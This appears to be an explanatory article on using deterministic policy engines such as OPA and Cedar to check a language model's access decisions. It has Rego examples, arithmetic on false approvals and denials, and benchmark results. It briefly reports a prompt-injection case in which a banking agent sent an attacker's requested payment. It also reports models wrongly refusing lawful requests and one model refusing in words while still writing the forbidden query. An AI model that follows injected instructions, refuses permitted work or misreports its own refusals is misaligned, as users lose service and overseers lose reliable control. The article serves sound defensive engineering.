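# Checking language-model authorisation decisions against a deterministic policy engine

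## Authorisation, policy engines and the ways to check a model's decision

Authorisation is the part of computer security that determines who may do what. Before a nurse can open a patient's file, a program can delete a record or a visitor's phone can open a smart lock, software must allow or deny the request. That software has traditionally applied fixed rules, but some newer systems use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. A model can make the wrong decision, and it can make different decisions on the same request. Some designers therefore pass the model's decision to a policy engine, software that takes a structured request, facts and written rules and always returns the same decision for the same inputs. The engine may confirm, block or replace the model's decision.

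The check's effectiveness depends on what the rules cover, where the engine gets its facts, and what the system is designed to do when the model and the engine disagree.

### The parts of an authorisation decision

An authorisation decision allows or denies a subject's request to perform an action on a resource in given circumstances. For example, Dana, a support worker at an online shop, asks to refund 180 euros to a customer named Jonas for order 7731. Dana is the subject, the refund is the action and the order is the resource. The circumstances include today's date, which determines how old the order is.

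*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, uses nearly the same four parts. The subject can be a person, a device or a program, so long as it acts for a person or organisation with the authority to do the thing. Circumstances are facts such as the time, the location or the current threat level, which belong to neither the subject nor the resource. The guide also separates authorisation from authentication, which checks that whoever logged in as Dana is entitled to that identity.

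*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a standard message format for these parts. A request must name the subject, action and resource, and may include a context describing the circumstances. The reply contains one true-or-false field, `decision`, and may include extra information, such as a reason or a requirement that the user log in again with stronger proof of identity. If the decision is false, the request must not go forward.

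Two pieces of software exchange these messages. A policy decision point works out the answer, and an enforcement point carries out or blocks the action accordingly. In Dana's case, the enforcement point is the shop's refund application, which sends the question and pays Jonas only if the answer allows it. This separation lets the shop change a limit without rewriting the application. It also makes a language model easy to add, because the enforcement point works the same way whatever produced the answer.

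### Roles and attributes

The shop sets four conditions for a refund. The worker must hold the support role, the amount may not exceed 200 euros, the order must be under 30 days old, and the order must not be the worker's own.

In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. This is enough to express "support workers may issue refunds" and little more. The shop could add roles to account for the amount and the order's age, such as one for small refunds and another for small refunds on recent orders. Hu and colleagues warn of this growth in the number of roles, which they call "role explosion". No role could express the ban on refunding one's own order, because that depends on the order as well as on Dana.

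Attribute-based access control checks properties of the subject, the resource and the circumstances against written rules, and treats a role as one property among many. A decision can therefore change when the rules don't. Order 7731 qualifies on day 29 and fails on day 30, although the rule and Dana's permissions are the same on both days. The disadvantage is that the system needs a source for every property, and a wrong purchase date can produce a wrong answer just as a wrong rule can.

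### How Open Policy Agent reaches a decision

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source, general-purpose policy engine whose rules are written in a language called Rego. It evaluates these rules over whatever structured data it receives and has no built-in concept of a user, a role or a refund, so the shop can pick its own field names.

An evaluation starts when the refund application sends OPA a query in JSON, a text format for structured data:

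```json
{
  "input": {
    "subject":  { "id": "dana" },
    "action":   { "name": "refund", "amount": 180 },
    "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "7731", "customer": "jonas" },
    "context":  { "order_age_days": 12 }
  }
}
```

Rules can read this material under the name `input`. They can also read facts that the shop loaded beforehand, under the name `data`. Here those facts are a table of staff roles:

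```json
{ "roles": { "dana": "support", "lee": "warehouse" } }
```

The *Philosophy* page of Open Policy Agent's (OPA) documentation lists several ways to supply OPA with facts. The shop can push the table to OPA whenever it changes, or OPA can download it periodically. A rule can also fetch a fact over the network during an evaluation. OPA keeps loaded tables in memory, so it can read them quickly, but it is working from a copy.

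The shop's conditions fit into one short rule:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action.name == "refund"
    data.roles[input.subject.id] == "support"
    input.action.amount <= 200
    input.context.order_age_days < 30
    input.resource.customer != input.subject.id
}
```

Every line inside the braces has to hold, and here each one does. OPA looks up "dana" in the table and finds "support", 180 is within 200, 12 is below 30, and "jonas" differs from "dana". `allow` is therefore true, and the application receives `{"result": true}`. To add a second route to approval, such as a higher limit for team leads, the policy's author would write another rule named `allow`, because rules that share a name combine as "or". Limits can also be stored in the data. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* includes a rule with a normal limit of 1,000, which a stored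 table raises to 10,000 for staff, so a staff request for 3,000 passes.

Now suppose that the order is 41 days old. The age condition fails, so the rule gives `allow` no value. Without a default, the result would be undefined rather than false, and the same would happen if the application did not send the age. The line `default allow := false` turns both cases into a denial, an approach called default deny, in which the system refuses any request that no rule allows.

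With the default line, OPA sends the application `{"result": false}` for the 41-day-old order. Without it, OPA sends the usual success code, 200, and an object with no `result`, according to Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference*. An application that pays out unless it receives `false` would then pay, while one that pays out only on `true` would not.

Even with the default line, a policy can allow a request when facts are missing. The introductory example from Open Policy Agent collects violations in a set and allows the request if the set is empty. The shop could do the same, with one violation for amounts above 200 euros and another for orders of 30 days or more. It could then tell Dana what is wrong with a request. But if the age is missing from the query, the age comparison yields no violation, the set stays empty and the refund goes through. To prevent this, the policy author has to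 make a missing age a violation too.

Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses in its products, has rules that permit and rules that forbid, and any forbid rule that applies overrides every permit. OpenFGA stores relationships, such as a user's membership of a team and that team's access to a folder, and searches them to answer a request. According to OpenFGA's *Policy Engines vs. Relationship Engines*, OPA and Cedar instead evaluate data that the caller supplies.

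### The same request before a language model

Suppose that the shop also gives Dana's request to a language model, along with the four conditions in plain English. For the 12-day-old order the model might return:

```json
{
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason": "Dana works in support, 180 euros is under the limit, the order is 12 days old and it belongs to Jonas."
}
```

The decision is paired with a reason, following the format that *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses for LACE, a smart-home access system that places OPA after the model. OPA returns `{"result": true}`, which agrees with the model's decision.

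For the 41-day-old order, imagine that Dana has added a note: the headset was broken when it arrived. A model might return:

```json
{
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason": "The amount is within the limit and the item was faulty on delivery, so the customer should not lose out because of the delay."
}
```

OPA returns `{"result": false}`. If the four conditions are the shop's whole policy, the model has made a false approval, meaning it allowed a request that the intended policy forbids. Refusing the 12-day-old order would be the opposite mistake, a false denial.

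A human supervisor might well accept the model's reason, but the conditions contain no exception for faulty goods. If the shop intended such an exception and nobody wrote it down, the model is right about the policy and OPA's answer is a false denial.

### Why anyone asks a model

A few lines of Rego can decide the refund as the shop defined it, so a model adds nothing there. A model is worth considering only when requests or conditions do not arrive as structured fields.

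People prefer to ask for things in plain language. Dana would rather type "Jonas's headset came broken, please give him his money back" than fill in a form, so something has to turn that sentence into an order number and an amount. Policies and requests can also describe the same event in different words. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets the lights come on when someone is in the living room, and a request that says a camera detected motion there. Unlike a person, a system that matches keywords may not recognise that both describe the same event.

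Vague conditions are harder for OPA to test. In another example from Cheng and colleagues, a child may watch television only at weekends, after homework, and when there is no emergency such as a fire alarm. OPA can test the day of the week, and it can test whether the homework is done if someone records it. But nobody can list in advance everything that counts as an emergency, and Cheng and colleagues instruct their model to judge whether the present situation qualifies.

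Rules like these are also personal preferences, and the people who hold them do not write Rego. When a developer translates their preferences into policy, mistakes can go unnoticed. Cheng and colleagues describe a parent who wants a smart lock to keep guests out after 10 pm. Because of a misunderstanding, the lock bars guests only until midnight and lets them in at 2 am.

Windley (2025), in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, calls using a model as a policy engine a category error. He argues that software must use fixed logic to decide access before the model receives any sensitive data, because a prompt can guide a model but can't constrain it. That is hard to dispute for Dana's refund, where fixed rules state everything that matters. The argument is weaker for the emergency, because a fixed rule has to rely on a stand-in, such as whether the smoke alarm is sounding,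 and will be wrong whenever the stand-in is.

Using the engine to check the model is difficult because the conditions that make a model attractive tend to be the ones the engine cannot evaluate alone. A policy author can write `input.context.emergency == true` in Rego, but something has to fill in that field. If the model fills it in, the engine can apply the rule but cannot check whether there is an emergency.

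### Ways to combine the model and the engine

There are at least five ways to arrange the model and the policy engine. They all give the same result when the two agree, so the table shows only the remaining cases.

| Arrangement | Model would allow, engine denies | Model would deny, engine allows | Engine has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: the action needs approval from both | Deny | Deny | Deny |
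| Override: the engine's answer replaces the model's wherever there is one | Deny | Allow | Model's answer |
| Asking again: a disagreement sends the request back to the model | Depends on the new answer | Depends on the new answer | Model's first answer, unless the designer chooses denial |
| Engine first: the model decides only what the rules leave open | Deny | Allow | Model's answer |
| Engine alone: the model only prepares the input | Deny | Allow | Deny |

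If OPA can only veto the model's approvals, it blocks the refund on the 41-day-old order whatever the model's reason for approving it. But it cannot overturn the model's decision if the model wrongly refuses a refund on the 12-day-old order.

An override can correct both mistakes, but it leaves the model a part to play only if the rules can leave a question open. With `default allow := false`, OPA always has an answer and the model's verdict never counts. A shop that wanted to keep its hard limits and leave other refunds to the model's judgement would have to drop the default and write something like this:

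```rego
package refunds

verdict := "deny" if input.action.amount > 200
verdict := "deny" if input.context.order_age_days >= 30
```

A request that breaks neither limit gets an empty reply, and the model decides. The coverage of the rules is the share of requests that get a definite answer. A missing age can also produce an empty reply, so the application cannot tell a request that the rules leave open from one with missing facts, and it sends both to the model.

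Putting the engine first leads to the same final decisions as an override, but the model runs only on requests the rules don't settle. This saves time and money because an engine answers much faster than a model. Cheng and colleagues sort requests in a similar way before they check the model's answers. They leave keeping guests from the front door after 10 pm to the rules, and the child's television request to the model. However, the designer no longer learns how often the model contradicts the rules, which an override reveals by running the model on every request.

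When the model's decision differs from the engine's, the system can treat this as a warning and ask the model again with a new prompt, in the hope that it will find its mistake. LACE can do this or reject the model's answer outright. Asking again requires a rule for when to stop, since the model may repeat its answer. If the new prompt includes the engine's verdict, the model may just copy it, which has the same result as letting the engine override the model but takes longer.

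When the engine decides alone, the model only turns Dana's sentence into the JSON query for OPA. The model gives no verdict to check, but it can still get the query wrong. If Jonas has two recent orders and the model picks the wrong one, OPA applies the policy correctly but to the wrong order. The application can limit the damage by taking only the order number and the amount from the model and looking up the customer and the order's age itself.

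The same arrangement can work for software agents, in which a model picks and carries out steps by calling tools such as a refund function. The model proposes a call, and the engine decides whether it runs. The blog post *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (2026) recommends this for every tool call. Its example, a refund under 500 dollars on an order less than thirty days old, is close to Dana's. AWS offers a version in its AgentCore service. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar rules there can depend on a call's parameters, and the engine denies any call that no rule permits.

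An agent's model can still refuse a task before the engine receives any query, and *Policy-as-Code for Agents* recommends logging these refusals separately from the engine's denials. A customer may see the same apology in both cases, but only the engine's denial is evidence that a written rule blocked the request. The model may not refuse the same task again with the next prompt or model version.

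## What a check can and cannot guarantee, by logic alone

If a shop's written rules answer every refund request and the engine overrides the model, the shop could remove the model without changing any refunds. If the rules don't answer a request, the engine has nothing to compare with the model's verdict, so the verdict goes through unchecked. By this redundancy argument, the engine can check the model only on requests that the rules could decide without it.

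Giving the model a veto cannot improve decisions if the rules are complete and correct. The engine then allows only lawful requests, so the model can change the outcome only by refusing one of them.

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a system that sits between users and a web application and blocks requests for other people's records. It uses the application's database to identify who is asking and who owns the record, and it calls a language model only when fixed logic cannot settle the matter. In a comparison across six applications, fixed logic settled every incoming request without the model. OPA, given the same facts, blocked the same attacks and made the same number of false denials. The model helped in one test case, where the application's reply exposed another user's data and a check on the request alone missed it. Ndebugre notes that another way of inspecting replies might also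 have worked.

### Partial rules as limits on the model

The reply to the redundancy argument is that rules can decide some cases without deciding all of them. A policy author can write fixed denials, such as no refund above 200 euros, and fixed permissions, such as a refund for anyone who was charged twice. The model decides the remaining cases.

For any single request, either the engine or the model still contributes nothing to the decision. But the shop doesn't know in advance which requests will arrive or how badly the model will handle them, and fixed denials limit the damage. If one rule caps each refund at 200 euros and another caps the number of refunds at ten a day, the shop cannot lose more than 2,000 euros a day to refunds, even if the model is wrong every time. This holds as long as the engine receives the true amounts and the refund application enforces its decisions. Fixed permissions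 similarly protect customers from a model that refuses too many requests, but only if the engine can override the model.

The engine also needs a way to report that it has no answer. OASIS's *XACML v4.0*, a draft standard for access policies, defines four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. NotApplicable means no rule fits the request, while Indeterminate means the evaluation failed, for example because a fact was missing. OPA's empty reply in the refund example could mean either.

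A policy author who tries to cover every case may write incorrect rules. In Ndebugre's tests on artificial databases with shared records, a rule that only owners may open a record blocked three of five legitimate requests. A version that made no decision when the database relationships were ambiguous blocked none.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to couple models with rules, recommends sending the undecided cases to a person. The model attaches an assessment to each of these cases, and recurring verdicts become candidates for new rules. The catalogue warns against using the model's own confidence to choose which cases the rules decide, because a model that was confident and wrong would then skip the check when the system needed it.

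### Whether authorisation is a language problem

Windley would object to leaving any decision to a model. In *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, he argues that authorisation is a matter of authority, not of natural language. Models generate plausible language, he writes, and have "no intrinsic understanding of obligation, revocation, or consequence". Deciding access before the model sees any data also protects that data better than an instruction in a prompt, because a model can't reveal a record it never received. He does think models are useful for writing policies and asking questions about them. His companion post, *Policy Authoring and Analysis with AI* (2025), tells readers to expect an answer that names a specific policy and a concrete condition, and to stop if the model invents attributes.

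Windley also says that models are neither deterministic nor consistent. That is true of most model services, but engineers can change it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. After engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

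A model that gives the same answer on repeated runs can still change it in response to irrelevant changes in wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a case in which a DeepSeek model judged an agent's behaviour safe in all three runs. After the researchers replaced words in the policy with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", the model judged the same behaviour unsafe.

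Ravindran and Deochake (2026) point out in *ToolGuardian* that determinism does not make an engine's decisions correct. They gave the same facts and a complete policy to a logic-based engine, a hand-written program and a language model, and all three decided 20 of 20 test scenarios correctly. When they removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt, it got 15 right. The test set was small and they designed it together with the rules, but the result suggests that much of the accuracy came from the complete policy, regardless of which system applied it.

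Determinism has other benefits. *SOCpilot* (2026), which checks a model's proposed responses to security incidents, uses a rule engine because the engine gives repeatable results, lists each violation and does not change when a provider updates the model. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) sets out two properties of its engine that hold whatever the model proposes. The first is that the same request, evidence and policy version always produce the same decision and reasons, so an auditor can replay an old decision exactly, even if it was wrong. The second is that once a matching rule denies a request, adding rules that allow it cannot reverse the denial.

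The case for models is strongest where nobody can write down all the conditions. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied smartphone permissions, such as whether an app may use the phone's location. They argue that such decisions depend on circumstances that "cannot be exhaustively enumerated". They compared models' decisions with 14,682 decisions by users. A model matched the majority of users in up to 86% of tasks, but its agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%. The users' own decisions were an unreliable standard, since users who disagreed with a model that had read their stated preferences decided on reflection that they preferred its choice 49% of the time.

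The 27 tasks that described a specific situation divide much as they would under partial rules, into approvals, denials and undecided cases. In six, the app could not do what the user had just asked without the permission, so Groschupp and colleagues expected approval. In another six, the request had no apparent benefit or no connection to what the user was doing, so they expected denial. The remaining 15 depended on personal preference and had no expected answer. A policy author could try to write rules for the first two groups, but the preference cases have no correct decision for an engine to confirm. The study also assumed that apps would not try to manipulate the model, which may not hold for apps that want access.

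Windley's point about authority is compatible with some uses of a model's judgement. For example, a parent can let a model judge what counts as an emergency and constrain that judgement with fixed rules. The parent's decision to do so is itself an explicit grant of authority.

### How many false approvals a veto removes

The benefit of a veto depends on how many of the model's errors the rules cover and how often the engine makes the same error. One kind of veto blocks a request only when a rule denies it. When the rules have no answer, the request goes ahead if the model allows it. OASIS calls this way of combining decisions deny-overrides.

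Suppose the intended policy forbids 2,000 of 10,000 requests and permits the rest. The rates here are invented for illustration. If the model wrongly allows 5% of the forbidden requests, it makes 100 false approvals. The rules give a definite answer on 80 of those, and the other 20 go through. The engine errs on 3% of the 80 it covers, which lets through another 2.4 on average, so about 22 false approvals remain.

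In general:

```text
false approvals left = N_deny × a × (1 − c(1 − e))
```

N_deny is the number of requests that the system should deny, and a is the share of them that the model allows. Coverage, c, is the share of these false approvals on which the rules give a definite answer, and e is the chance that the engine also allows a covered one. The share of false approvals that the veto catches is therefore c(1 − e).

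In this example, making the engine perfect would remove only about two more false approvals, leaving 20, whereas raising coverage from 80% to 90% would leave about 13. However, c measures coverage of the model's errors, which can be much lower than coverage of requests. Models tend to err on vague conditions, and rules leave those conditions open. If the rules covered only 20% of the errors, about 81 of the 100 false approvals would remain, even if the same rules decided nearly all ordinary requests.

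The value of e is also easy to underestimate, because it is the engine's error rate on requests that the model has already got wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a similar problem in safety engineering. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a complex software system and a simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut down the reactor. If two such systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments with separately written programs have found that failures are not independent, because some demands are harder than others and tend to make both programs fail.

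Littlewood and Rushby's way around the problem is to make the second system so simple that engineers can plausibly claim it has no faults at all. The chance of joint failure is then at most P_A × P_B, where P_A is the chance that the complex system fails on a demand and P_B is the chance that the simple one contains any fault. They add a term, C, for causes common to both, such as a misunderstood requirement:

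```text
chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B
```

If P_A and P_B are both one in 1,000, their product is one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which would make the probability of the common causes ten times the product.

A policy engine resembles the simple system, but its rules can be wrong even if its software is correct. Littlewood and Rushby note that a proof of a program's correctness holds only relative to a specification, and an engine's specification is its written rules. *Reparo* (2026) compared policies written by a model with those already in software repositories. For the better of two models, the two sets disagreed on 13.5% of 1,450 requests, and an engine could run either set without error and still return the wrong decision.

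If the model and the engine rely on the same facts, e can rise further. For example, if both read order dates from a database with many wrong entries, the engine might repeat half of the model's covered errors, making e 50%. It would then miss 40 of the 80 covered errors, and 60 of the original 100 false approvals would remain.

### What happens to lawful requests

The model in this example allows 98% of the 8,000 lawful requests, or 7,840, and wrongly refuses 160. If the engine wrongly vetoes 1% of the 7,840, it adds about 78 wrong refusals. The veto also removes about 78 wrong approvals, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal.

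The table compares this veto with two of the arrangements described earlier. The strict veto requires explicit approval from both the model and the engine. In this example, the rules give no answer for 20% of the lawful requests that the model allows. For the override, c and e have the same values for the model's false denials as for its false approvals, and the engine wrongly allows 1% of the 1,900 requests that the model correctly refuses.

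| Arrangement | False approvals | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 160 |
| Veto only where a rule denies | 22 | 238 |
| Strict veto | 2 | 1,806 |
| Override | 41 | 114 |

The strict veto stops 20 more false approvals than the limited one, but it refuses 1,568 more lawful requests. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. On 1,215 requests taken from OpenFGA and Cedar examples, one model made a single false approval and ten false denials. Requiring a second model's approval as well removed the false approval but blocked 171 lawful requests that the first model had allowed. The second reviewer was a model, not a policy engine, but a strict veto likewise requires both to approve.

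Neither kind of veto can correct the model's own false denials. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents on 135 pairs of situations, with the same request authorised in one and unauthorised in the other. When the models knew who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do, they handled both situations correctly in 49% of pairs. A perfect check that blocked every unauthorised action would raise this only to 63%, because in the other 37% the model failed to carry out the authorised request, so the check had no action to allow or block.

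In the table, the override reduces the model's 160 false denials to about 36, but the engine's own wrong denials bring the total back up to 114. The override also turns 19 of the model's correct refusals into false approvals, which a veto cannot do.

Suppose a system asks the model again when the model and the engine disagree, and refuses the request if they still disagree. The second answer can change the outcome only when the model first denied a request that the engine allows. If the model allowed a request that the engine denied, the system refuses it whether or not the model changes its answer. Asking again therefore works like a veto that can recover some false denials, with the risk that the model abandons a correct refusal because the engine was wrong.

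If the system accepts the model's second answer instead, the model can correct its own mistakes and override some of the engine's. But the system no longer guarantees the fixed limits, because the model can approve a forbidden request twice. A changed answer is also weak evidence that the model has found a mistake, because a change of wording alone can flip a verdict. With either approach, the system asks again only when the model and the engine disagree, so it never revisits errors that the rules don't cover or that the engine shares.

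### Errors that a check catches and errors that it misses

The formula treats all covered errors alike, but whether an engine can catch an error depends on its cause.

| Cause of the false approval | Example | Can the engine catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored limit | The model approves 250 euros out of sympathy | Yes, if it receives the true amount |
| Misread role | The model takes a warehouse worker for support staff | Yes, if its table of roles is correct |
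| Persuasive wording | The requester claims that a manager has agreed | Yes, if the requester's text cannot alter its facts |
| Run-to-run variation | The model refuses a request in one run and allows it in the next | Yes, where a rule denies the request |
| Wrong fact | The database has the wrong purchase date | No, if it uses the same database |
| Wrong or absent rule | Nobody wrote down the ban on refunding one's own order | No |
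| Harmful purpose | A worker refunds a friend who has no complaint | No, if the refund meets every condition |
| Harmful sequence | Many small refunds together empty an account | Only with a rule about sequences and a record of earlier steps |

How well the engine resists persuasion depends on where it gets its facts. In BACGuard, writing "I own this" in a request doesn't affect the engine's decision, because ownership comes from the database. If a model filled in the owner field from the request, the same sentence could lead both the model and the engine to the wrong decision.

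A check removes run-to-run variation only where the engine determines the outcome. If the engine can veto the model's approvals, a refund above the limit always fails, but a refund the policy permits still depends on the model's answer, which may differ from one day to the next.

When a necessary fact is missing, reasoning cannot replace it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) proves this for two situations that look identical to the decider but require opposite decisions. A deterministic decider gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. A decider that allows at random with probability p is right with probability p in one situation and 1 − p in the other, which averages one half. The proof covers both models and engines, so their agreement is no reassurance if both lack the fact. *ResidualAuth* (2026) distinguishes two possible additions in its formal model: an authenticated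 read, which can supply a missing fact, and a hard gateway, which controls whether a proposed action takes effect. A gateway that uses the same incomplete description as the language model also lacks the missing fact.

The effect of a missing rule depends on the default. The engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) allows an action when no policy matches, so a gap in the rules lets harmful actions through. Under default deny, the same gap blocks lawful actions. A wrong rule can be just as disruptive. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model to turn written policies into rules for an agent's tool calls. An instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed to log in, until the user had logged in. Their compiler checks for such faults before the rules take effect.

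Yu and colleagues also found a harmful act that the rules permitted. They tested a banking agent that read documents containing an attacker's instructions, and their rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 test cases, however, the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for, but to someone the customer had paid before. The policy allowed payments to known recipients, so the engine let these through. A check on why the agent was making the payment might have stopped it, but would again require a judgement about purpose.

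Harmful sequences are a less fundamental problem, because a policy author can write rules about them. Ravindran and Deochake describe an agent that reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an external site for sharing code. The agent is allowed to take either action alone, but the two together can carry private records out of the company. The hand-written program in their test classified all eight multi-step scenarios correctly when it had rules for such combinations. Without those rules, it allowed four harmful sequences, though it still classified every single-step scenario correctly.

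## Benchmarks of models deciding access requests on their own

How much a check can achieve depends on how many mistakes the model makes without one. Researchers count these mistakes with benchmarks, which are sets of requests with correct answers. Depending on the benchmark, the answers come from a policy engine, human experts, or the people whose data would be accessed.

### Requests with an engine's answers

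Jing and colleagues built AuthorizationPairs in October 2026. It includes 1,594 requests from public OpenFGA and Cedar examples, and the two engines supply the correct answers. The researchers tested three models on 1,215 of these requests, of which the policies permit 767 and forbid 448. Each model received the policy, the request and the relevant facts.

| Model, October 2026 | False approvals (of 448) | False denials (of 767) | Unusable answers | Correct |
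|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 111 | 0 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 174 | 6 | 84.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B did only slightly better than a program that allows everything, which would score 63.1%. In the earlier example with 2,000 forbidden requests, Qwen3.5-9B would wrongly approve about 1,165. Qwen3.5-27B would wrongly approve four or five, so a check would have very few errors to catch.

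The two Qwen models differ in how they answered as well as in size. The larger one reasoned in writing before it answered and produced a median of 2,733 tokens, or pieces of text, per request, while the smaller one answered directly and produced two. One error in 448 requests is too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The true rate could be around 1% even if the requests were independent, and many of them share a policy. The models may also have seen some of these public examples in training.

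Qwen3.5-27B's one false approval let a user called Bob view a root folder. Bob owns a document in the folder, but under the policy this doesn't give him access to the folder. GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy, wrongly denied a user called Diana access to an expense claim she had submitted. The policy counts a submitter as an editor and an editor as a viewer, so she had permission to view it. A policy engine follows such chains mechanically. Letting the engine veto approvals would have prevented Bob's access, and letting it override denials as well would have corrected both errors.

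That success is guaranteed, though, because the engine generated the benchmark's correct answers. In the formula for the false approvals that remain after a veto, coverage is therefore 100% and the engine's error rate is zero. The benchmark measures how many errors a model makes, but not how many of them an organisation's own incomplete rules would catch.

The task was also easier because every request named a user, a permission and an object, and came with the relevant facts. The models didn't have to work out from a typed message which of Jonas's two orders Dana meant, or find out whether the purchase date in the database was right, and the benchmark doesn't measure mistakes in those steps. Only 34 of the 1,215 requests came from Cedar, so the scores mostly measure how well models trace relationships, not how well they apply limits on amounts or dates.

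### Plain-language questions about a database

Benchmarks built on databases remove some of this help, because the request starts as an ordinary question. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) used Spider and BIRD, two collections that pair each question with a correct query in SQL, the standard database language. They gave every database four roles, with access ranging from the whole database to a few harmless tables. For each question and role, a program then checked whether the role could see every table and column the answer required. The model had to write the query if the role permitted it and refuse otherwise.

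The researchers scored refusals with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's refusals that were right with the share of forbidden questions it refused. In October 2025, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 on Spider and 0.70 on BIRD, which has larger databases. Mistral 7B scored 0.60 and 0.55. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the types of mistake they made are more informative than their scores.

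Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query. An application that checks for the refusal would stop, but one that checks for SQL would run the query. Other models allowed queries that read a forbidden column in a permitted table, or invented columns. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, describe a related fault across 21,502 combinations of question and role. A model may apply the role's rules correctly in its reasoning and still write a query that breaks them.

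A fixed check on the final query catches all of these, since it looks only at the query's tables and columns, not the model's reasoning. But Fei and Yang point out that blocking a query doesn't resolve the request. In their example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The obvious query reads employee records that the analyst isn't allowed to see, so the database rejects it. The rejection doesn't show whether the model should have refused the request or could have written another query using only permitted data.

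Fei and Yang's answer key also has a gap that an engine with the same rules would share. If a role may read hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries, a query that multiplies the two permitted columns complies with the policy but reveals the salary. The benchmark treats this query as permitted because it considers only the columns that a query names.

### Longer policies and several permissions at once

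Klisura and colleagues found that models make more mistakes as policies get longer. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.81 on BIRD policies that averaged about 2,700 characters and 0.63 on policies of about 22,700. A deterministic engine evaluates a long policy as exactly as a short one.

Some of the published figures contradict each other, so it is unclear which kind of mistake increased. For the short policies, the model refused 91.8% of the forbidden questions, so it could have wrongly permitted at most 8.2%, but the same table gives a false-approval rate of 12.8%.

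Klisura and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a set of invented workplace requests that depend on one, three or five permissions. The correct answer may be full access, partial access or rejection. The model's F1, averaged over the three answers, was 0.29 with one permission, 0.23 with three and 0.20 with five. Random guessing would score higher, at about 0.33, if the three answers were equally common, so their prompt may explain part of the failure. With instructions that spelled out when partial access was appropriate, the same model has scored above 0.6 on each answer for requests with one permission, but still only about 0.2 for requests with five.

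A model wrote most of the OrgAccess examples and people corrected some of them, so the benchmark's answer key is less certain than one produced by an engine. A true-or-false decision also cannot express partial access, so an engine could handle it only if someone first split the request into parts that the engine could allow or deny separately.

### A second model as the reviewer

Klisura and colleagues had one model write an SQL query and a second model check it against the policy. When GPT-4o-mini did both, the refusal score rose from 0.80 without a reviewer to 0.88 on Spider, and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. When Llama 3.1 8B reviewed GPT-4o-mini's queries instead, the Spider score fell to 0.68, lower than with no reviewer.

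Once the query is written, this reviewer must list its tables and columns and compare them with the role's permissions. An ordinary program can do this exactly, and Fei and Yang used one to prepare their answer key.

Jing and colleagues measured the effect of adding a second reviewer that can only veto. They replayed stored answers from the October 2026 tests and approved a request only if every model in the chain had approved it. Placing GPT-OSS Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed one false approval but blocked 171 lawful requests. GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly denied 166 of them and gave no usable answer for the other five. On this mix of requests, the second reviewer is worth having only if one false approval does more harm than 171 wrongful refusals.

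Putting a strong reviewer after a weak model gave a much better trade-off. Qwen3.5-27B removed 260 of Qwen3.5-9B's 261 false approvals and blocked only eight lawful requests that the smaller model had allowed. Compared with using Qwen3.5-27B alone, however, including the smaller model only added refusals, and the chain approved 109 fewer lawful requests.

The engine that produced the answer key would have removed Qwen3.5-27B's false approval without blocking any lawful request. If its decisions had overridden the model's, it would also have corrected the ten false denials. A real engine with faulty rules would do worse, but its mistakes would be easier to fix than a reviewing model's, because someone could trace each one to a rule or fact and correct it.

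### The same operation under different permissions

A model could score well on some benchmarks by learning which actions sound dangerous. To rule this out, AuthorizationPairs also has 50 plain-language scenarios in which the operation and policy stay fixed and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a manager's delegation may be active in one version and withdrawn in another. The operation is permitted in two versions of each scenario and forbidden in the other two, so a model that always allows or always refuses gets half of them wrong. Three people with security experience labelled the 200 versions independently and agreed on 186.

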